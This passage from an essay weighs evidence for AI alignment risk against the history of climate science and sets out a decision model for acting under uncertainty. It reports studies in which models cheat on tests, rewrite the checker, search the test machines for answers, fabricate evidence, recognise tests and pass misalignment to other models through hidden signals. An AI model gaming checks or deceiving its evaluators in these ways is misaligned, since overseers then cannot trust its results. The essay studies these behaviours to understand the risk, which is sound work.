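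Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to praise cheating and kept its view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without this training. The model's statements about cheating were a poor predictor of how the habit would spread.

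Bad behaviour can pass from one model to another. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 that wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned.

Part of the objection still stands, because the spread is far from complete. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting misalignment as broad "yet uneven" across questions. Betley and colleagues found more of it when a question resembled the training examples in form. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of the others. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the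 rate fell to 39%. In his largest experiment, with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread widely on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

### Whether language models have goals

A language model calculates how likely each word fragment is to come next. A surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. No step in this procedure specifies a goal, and the same model will write as different characters on request. Some people conclude that it is a mistake to talk about what a model "wants".

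The technology writer Glyn Moody has made a similar complaint about news coverage. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), he calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but hides important issues. He does not dismiss the danger, and the same article discusses researchers who want AI development to slow down. But if "rogue" makes readers imagine a resentful machine, they may overlook the company that decided to run it.

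For safety, it matters whether a system keeps working towards the same result when something blocks its path. A car's navigation system does this when you miss a turning and it finds another route, though it has no desire to reach the destination. The alignment argument doesn't depend on whether a model wants anything, which no experiment can yet settle.

By that standard, AI agents do have goals while they work. When Kouremetis told models not to look up the answers, the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards searching the computers that ran the test. AISI saw models try several ways of cheating in one attempt. Each time, the models changed their method but kept working towards a pass.

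But these goals came from the task, and there is little sign that they outlast it. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour they recorded "non-goal-directed", and the model's answers don't seem to serve any plan. Telling a stranger that AI should enslave humans only makes people more suspicious of the model. Fabricating evidence in Jose and Stastny's trading scenario would serve a plan, but the researchers had written the temptation into the story. So the objection fails for short-term goals, but none of these tests shows that a model has a lasting goal of its own, which the most serious alignment arguments require.

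### Where early alignment arguments fared badly

The same experiments fit poorly with the older alignment arguments. Barnett describes a diagram from Soares's 2017 talk with two arrows, one for giving the machine the right objective and one for making sure it maximises that objective. This suggests a machine that pursues a single fixed objective exactly. Someone expecting such a machine would not have predicted that the models Betley and colleagues trained would be harmful without pursuing anything in particular, or that one added sentence would change what the model in Jose and Stastny's experiment learned from the same cheating.

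Another claim in a simple version of the argument is that a powerful learner will exploit any flaw in the measure. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic game in which a model had to reach a target number. Training rewarded the model equally for solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the program that checked the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat, and the other six got better at arithmetic.

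This reassurance is limited because cheating was easy to introduce. Khalifa and colleagues collected worked answers from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept those that passed the check. This is a common way to prepare training data, but fewer than 200 of the 15,599 examples kept (about 1.2%) had passed by cheating. After training on these examples, several previously honest models learned to cheat during the same reinforcement learning. One cheated more than 96% of the time, and some of the cheating carried over to ordinary programming tests. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed honest throughout, so a flawed measure does not always lead to cheating.

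AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models become more capable, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. On Gray Swan's test, one of OpenAI's newest models has the lowest cheating rate of all. Cheating would rise with ability if stronger systems were always better at finding loopholes and always used them, but that prediction did not hold. AISI also raises a weaker but sensible concern that a stronger model's cheating may be harder to notice and do more damage, so the danger could grow while the rate stays the same.

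### Absorption in a tube and carbon dioxide in the air

The training experiments are alignment's closest equivalent to Rubens and Ladenburg's 1905 measurements of absorption. Researchers change one thing, such as whether a model can cheat, and measure the effect. The results support the first step of the alignment argument, that training can leave a system with behaviour its developers did not intend. But like Koch's experiment with a tube of gas, they cover a narrow range. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of tasks, and Khalifa and colleagues used models with at most about eight billion parameters. Extrapolating from these results to far more capable systems is at least as risky as extrapolating from 30 cm of gas to the whole atmosphere.

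The equivalent of Keeling's measurements at Mauna Loa would be regular checks of the AI systems people actually use, with the same instrument each time. Gray Swan's tracker could become something like this, but it has only just started. OpenAI compared two of its own models in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike Keeling's readings, which rose every year, these results fell, but they cover only two models.

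A model may also recognise a test, a difficulty Keeling did not have, and OpenAI says that this limits what the test's results show. A company could also train its models on the test questions, which would lower the score without changing much else. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to prevent this. The complaints that users post online resemble the nineteenth-century carbon dioxide readings that Callendar had to sort through. Many of the complaints are probably sound, but nobody can read a trend from them.

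Plass calculated degrees of warming from measured absorption, but nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe from how often an AI model cheats. Halving the cheating rate might halve the danger, or it might hardly change it because the remaining cases account for most of the danger. Alignment also has no counterpart to the measured warming, since no AI system has yet pursued a lasting goal of its own and done harm on the scale that alignment arguments describe.

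Climate scientists could also study the ice ages, which showed that the Earth's temperature can change by several degrees, but AI researchers have no earlier case of machines more capable than people to study.

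## How to act when the advice may point the wrong way

A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. In 1866 an Austrian warship rammed and sank an Italian ironclad at the Battle of Lissa. Because of that one success, all the major navies treated the ram as a main weapon of their battleships for about thirty years. No ship sank an enemy ironclad by ramming it in wartime again, but several rammed ships from their own navy in peacetime, so the rams mostly hurt their own side. A reader of Muehlhauser and Sinick suggested this as an example of planning for the wrong war.

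Arrhenius's case shows that someone can find a real mechanism and misjudge whether its effect is good. It is poor evidence of how common this mistake is, because people remember Arrhenius for being right about carbon dioxide. Carl Shulman told Sinick that a ratio of successes to failures would be almost meaningless, but thought that consistent differences between the two groups might still be interesting. Another reader compared lists of successful predictions to choosing ten particular coin flips and being amazed that they all came up heads.

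Suppose people make 1,000 long-range forecasts and 100 come true. If historians remember half of the successes and one in fifty of the failures, their list has 50 successes and 18 failures, which makes a 10% success rate look like 74%.

Lists of failures can mislead too. A reader of MIRI's published findings pointed out that people sometimes heed a warning and avoid the danger, which makes a good warning look like a false alarm. Another reader proposed choosing a subject and checking every long-term prediction about it, for instance in the first 100 studies from a database search.

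The grant-maker Open Philanthropy tried something similar, and its *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* concludes that it is hard to learn much from old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Many are too vague to check, few state how confident the forecaster was, and there is usually no simple method to compare them with. A 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 is too vague to mark right or wrong, and so is Arrhenius's "noticeable" change within "a few centuries".

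A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual level was about 370. Extending a straight line through the measurements from 1959 to 1971 gives only about 351, an error about twice as large.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, avoided most of these problems by asking experts precise questions and scoring their answers. But the results he published in 2005 mostly covered forecasts one to five years ahead, which is a short time for anyone planning around AI or the climate.

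AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked instead for people who had acted decades ahead on a severe new problem, without wide scientific concern or feedback on whether their efforts were working. It examined 20 leads for about half an hour each and found no clear example. Most people who prepared for a distant problem had more feedback than the researchers expected. Those preparing for Hurricane Katrina, for example, could learn from earlier hurricanes. Either people working on AI risk will also get useful feedback, or their problem is unusual. Recent tests of AI models are some evidence that they will get it, at least for systems that aren't yet powerful enough to do irreparable harm.

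### Considerations that reverse the advice

A crucial consideration is a fact or argument that, once noticed, reverses or greatly changes what one should do. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, gives the example of a hiker who adjusts her course by a degree or two, then notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose, which makes her adjustments worthless.

Such considerations can follow one another. Bostrom gives a chain of arguments about whether to fund nanotechnology:

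1. Fund it, because it could improve medicine, manufacturing and energy.
2. Don't fund it, because people could use it to make terrible weapons.
3. Fund it, because somebody will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there first.
4. Don't add funding, because the responsible people are already ahead, and going faster leaves less time to prepare.
5. Fund it immediately, because serious preparation starts only when a large project does, and a project that starts earlier takes longer.
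6. Oppose funding, because superintelligent AI could remove the danger from nanotechnology but not the other way round, so AI should come first.
7. Don't oppose funding, because that would alienate scientists whose cooperation could make the technology safer.

The third argument resembles Altman's argument for starting OpenAI, and the fourth resembles the reply of OpenAI's critics. Stopping at either can sound equally sensible. Bostrom thinks ordinary life produces fewer of these reversals because billions of people have already tried to stay healthy and raise families, and have seen what works.

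A more recent argument would reverse even the advice to make AI safer. *AI Safety* (2024) describes a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and has a worse fall. Similarly, a safety measure makes things worse if the AI system is certain to fail eventually, the measure lets it become more powerful before it fails, and a more powerful system does more damage.

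The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but one of them, that failure is certain, is doubtful. Safety work might prevent the failure or limit the damage. The argument applies best to a measure that hides small failures and leaves large ones possible. Critics of RLHF feared that it was such a measure.

### Cluelessness

Bostrom's chain of arguments has no obvious end, so someone who has reached the seventh may wonder whether to trust it. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves asks when this kind of ignorance should trouble us.

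Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them may then conceive different children, one of whose descendants may become a dictator. These effects don't fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel out exactly. But leaving her at the kerb could just as plausibly produce a dictator. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and argues that the two possibilities should get equal probabilities, so they drop out of the decision.

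Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with. It occurs when there are real reasons to expect both large, hard-to-foresee benefits and large harms from an action, and it is unclear how to weigh them. For example, bednets save children from malaria, but they also change the size of the population. There are serious arguments that this change could be good or bad, with effects larger than the direct benefit. Giving the two outcomes equal odds would be arbitrary, because the arguments on the two sides are not symmetrical.

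*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that this distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a post on an online forum, also goes further than she does. He argues from unawareness, meaning that people have never thought of some possible outcomes and picture others too vaguely to evaluate. His argument has three premises:

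- To prefer one action for the good of everyone, a person needs grounds to expect that an ideal reasoner who could add up all the consequences would prefer it too.
- A person whose understanding of the consequences is too vague has no such grounds.
- Everyone's understanding is that vague once all consequences count, including those in the distant future and elsewhere in the universe.

He concludes that concern for total consequences gives no reason to choose one action over another. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

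Ngo, one of the critics DiGiovanni answers, objects that everyday decisions also involve unknowns, yet nobody thinks we are clueless about them. DiGiovanni replies that we understand everyday decisions much better, and that people trying to improve the whole future have more often found considerations that reversed their advice. *The Train to Arbitraryland* answers that nobody can say where best guesses stop being trustworthy, and that the better choice would be clear in at least some contrived cases, such as a button guaranteed to cause a catastrophe.

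Nobody has to settle this in the greenhouse case. People could see that 4°C of warming would flood coasts without working out its effects on the whole universe. Advice about AI depends more on the distant future when its purpose is to prevent human extinction. But whether a new company will speed up a race is a question about the next few years, and evidence can help answer it.

### A model of undiscovered reversals

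Suppose some advice looks right, but k considerations remain undiscovered, and each independently has a probability q of reversing it. Two reversals cancel out, so the advice is right if the number of reversals is even.

Let p be the chance that the advice is right after some of the considerations. One more changes this to p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong, which is 2p − 1, therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2q each time. It starts at 1, so after k considerations:

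p = (1 + (1 − 2q)^k)/2

With q at 0.2 and k at 3, p is 0.608, the sum of the 51.2% chance of no reversals and the 9.6% chance of exactly two.

If following right advice gains 100 and following wrong advice loses 100, acting now is worth 60.8 − 39.2, or 21.6 on average. If people first learn whether the advice is right and act only if it is, they gain 60.8 on average, minus whatever the delay loses. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay destroys more than about 64% of the gain. If p is the probability that the advice is right, the break-even share is (1 − p)/p.

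| Chance that each consideration reverses the advice | Undiscovered considerations | Chance the advice is right | Value of acting now | Loss from delay at which acting now is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 76% | 51 | 32% |
| 20% | 1 | 80% | 60 | 25% |
| 20% | 3 | 61% | 22 | 64% |
| 20% | 10 | 50.3% | 0.6 | 99% |
| 30% | 3 | 53% | 6 | 88% |

The last column stays the same when the stakes rise. If the gain and the loss are both a thousand times larger, then acting on uncertain advice and finding out whether it is right are both worth a thousand times more.

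Waiting looks good here partly because the model assumes that people learn everything they need to know. Suppose they discover only one of the three considerations. There is an 80% chance that it doesn't change the advice, which is then 68% likely to be right. Otherwise they do nothing. Waiting is then worth 28.8 before any cost of delay, and it is better only if the delay reduces the gain by less than about 13%. Conditions were less favorable to waiting in the first decades after Ångström's paper, because few people were looking for further considerations.

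Waiting can also do harm. If the danger causes damage of 40 while people study it, acting now is better even if the delay leaves the later gain intact. If the delay also halves that gain, damage of about 9 is enough to make acting now better.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the considerations are independent. If only one of the three can be true at a time, the chance of a reversal is 60%, so the advice is probably wrong. If they are all true or all false together, the advice is 80% likely to be right. Real considerations are often connected. For example, learning how fast fuel use would grow would have given Arrhenius reason to expect warming to be both earlier and more harmful.

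Nobody knows q either. Every step in Bostrom's nanotechnology chain reverses the advice, but he chose those arguments because they did, and left out the considerations that changed nothing. Estimating q from such a chain repeats the mistake of judging forecasters in general by the famous ones.

As long as q is below one half, the model favours acting over doing nothing, though perhaps only slightly. DiGiovanni would say that putting q below one half assumes what is in dispute, since he sees no direct evidence that people judge total consequences better than chance. Greaves considers representing such doubt with a range of probabilities. If q could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, the value of acting now on the three-consideration advice ranges from 21.6 to −0.8. One rule she discusses permits both acting and not acting here, and a stricter rule permits neither. The model is better for comparing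 policies than for deciding whether a particular piece of advice is right.

### Measuring and taking reversible steps

In this model, a measurement is valuable when it might show that the advice points the wrong way. Keeling's measurements showed that carbon dioxide was building up, but someone who expected pleasant warming could have welcomed every reading. The woman with the damp cellar had the same problem with her thermometer. She needed to measure moisture, because moisture was what could make her plan go wrong.

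Tests of how often AI models cheat are evidence about the mechanism behind AI risk, but they are much less useful for deciding whether careful people should start another frontier company. That decision depends on whether the company would make its rivals more careful and how much sooner dangerous systems would arrive, and people have measured both far less.

A reversible step can be better than waiting. Suppose people can try something, notice if it is going wrong, and stop after losing 10 instead of 100. With the same 60.8% chance of being right, trying it is worth 60.8 − 3.9, or about 57. Waiting is better only if the delay loses less than about 6% of the gain.

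Bostrom likewise advises against acting hastily, "particularly in ways that are irrevocable". By this standard, the reflecting particles that Revelle's group proposed for the oceans were safer than Budyko's plan to melt the Arctic ice permanently. Burning extra coal to improve the climate would have been a poor experiment because some of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for thousands of years.

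Steps can be harder to reverse than they seem. OpenAI's founders could stop publishing their research, but they couldn't take back what others had already learned from it. If a company closes, its former staff may start others. The short waiting periods Amodei proposed in 2026 are easier to undo, though a company that loses its lead by waiting may not regain it.

### Broad and targeted efforts

In 2013 Muehlhauser suspected that broad efforts, such as improving how institutions make decisions, would be safer than targeted ones. The model gives this some support. Suppose a broad effort has only one undiscovered consideration that could reverse it, while a targeted one has three. With q at 0.2, the broad effort is worth 60% of its possible gain and the targeted one 21.6%. The broad effort is therefore better if its possible gain is more than 36% of the targeted effort's.

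The best example on MIRI's list was a think tank in India that the Ford Foundation set up about ten years before the country's 1991 financial crisis. The economist Lant Pritchett told GiveWell that the think tank had seemed to achieve nothing for ten years, but had influenced most of the officials who then led India's recovery. He credited it with an effect worth trillions of dollars. Sinick could not find anyone to confirm the story, and people tend to remember successes like this one.

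Broad research worked well in the greenhouse case. Military studies of infrared radiation helped answer the saturation objection, and the Navy paid for much of the ocean research at Scripps, though none of this work was meant to predict the climate. A philanthropist in 1910 who didn't know whether warming would be good could have paid for better measurements of absorption and seawater chemistry, which would have been useful either way.

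But broad efforts can also do harm. Economic growth improved many lives but also produced most of the carbon dioxide. Bostrom finds it very difficult to tell whether faster growth is good for humanity's long-term survival. He is even unsure whether it helps the world when a secretary sets up a mailing list for Oxford's computer science department. The list saves everyone a little time, but its main effect on the world might be to bring AI slightly closer. His doubt is hard to refute, but the effect is too small to be a good reason not to set up the list.

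### Waiting or acting early

The best argument for acting early is that some harm can't be undone, so learning that the advice was right doesn't help once the disaster has happened. Suppose the disaster has a fixed chance of happening each year and early action would prevent it. In the example with three considerations, waiting is better until the total chance of disaster during the wait passes 64%. That takes about 200 years if the yearly chance is 0.5%, about 20 years if it is 5%, and about 10 years if it is 10%. Waiting only helps if people can learn within that time whether the advice is right.

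An unnecessary slowdown of AI would delay some of its benefits, including medical advances that would have saved lives in the meantime, but a mistaken race to build AI first could do permanent harm. Someone who thinks both plans are equally likely to be wrong therefore has more reason to try the slowdown. This argument is weaker if slowing down lets a more reckless group win the race, because the harm from that could be permanent too.

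Acting early also doesn't require certainty that the danger is real. Shulman estimated that about $100 million spent on tracking asteroids had removed at most a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. At that price, removing a 9% risk would be worth $9 trillion. He thought no actual work on AI could remove nearly that much risk, but he argued that a far smaller reduction would justify a great deal of spending. Unlike asteroid tracking, however, many AI proposals could increase the danger they are meant to reduce.

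The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out gases that destroy the ozone layer, is the best example of decisive action that Sinick's readers mentioned. Governments acted before most of the damage had happened. But one reader pointed out that scientists had already confirmed the gases' effect by experiment, so the treaty better supports acting soon after a good measurement than acting without one.

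Robin Hanson thinks most work on AI risk has come too early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he gives two general reasons to wait: people will know more later, and they can save their resources until then. At 5% interest, $1 million grows to $4.3 million in thirty years. He imagines people in the year 1000 trying to solve nuclear war or social media addiction with no idea what the machines looked like or how people used them.

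Hanson's warning applies especially to anyone who carries one trend to its extreme while assuming the rest of the world stays the same. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) criticises the scenario in which one AI suddenly overwhelms everybody in a world of weak, slowly improving computers. He expects many competing systems to improve gradually, and people to deal with most problems as they appear. For example, a taxi company would soon notice if its scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, and could replace it.

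He allows an exception if powerful AI could appear suddenly in one place and nobody could influence it afterwards, because people would then have to prepare beforehand. He also thinks a few people should always be asking whether it is time to start. In 2019 he suggested a dozen might be enough, or perhaps 100 if their work was useful for other reasons.

Hanson's advice depended on how far away AI was, and in 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century off. That estimate now looks much too long, given how much programming and research AI already does at the leading companies. His preference for studying concrete systems has held up better, but it is no longer a reason to wait, because researchers now have plenty of them.

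The newspaper in Selma made the mistake Hanson warns about when it extrapolated the warming trend all the way to boiling. Arrhenius made the opposite mistake when he did not project the growth in coal use even a few decades ahead. He could have calculated how another thirty years of 4% growth would change the air, then checked the projection against the coal figures every few years. That would have taken very little effort, and he would not have had to decide in 1908 whether to burn more coal or less.
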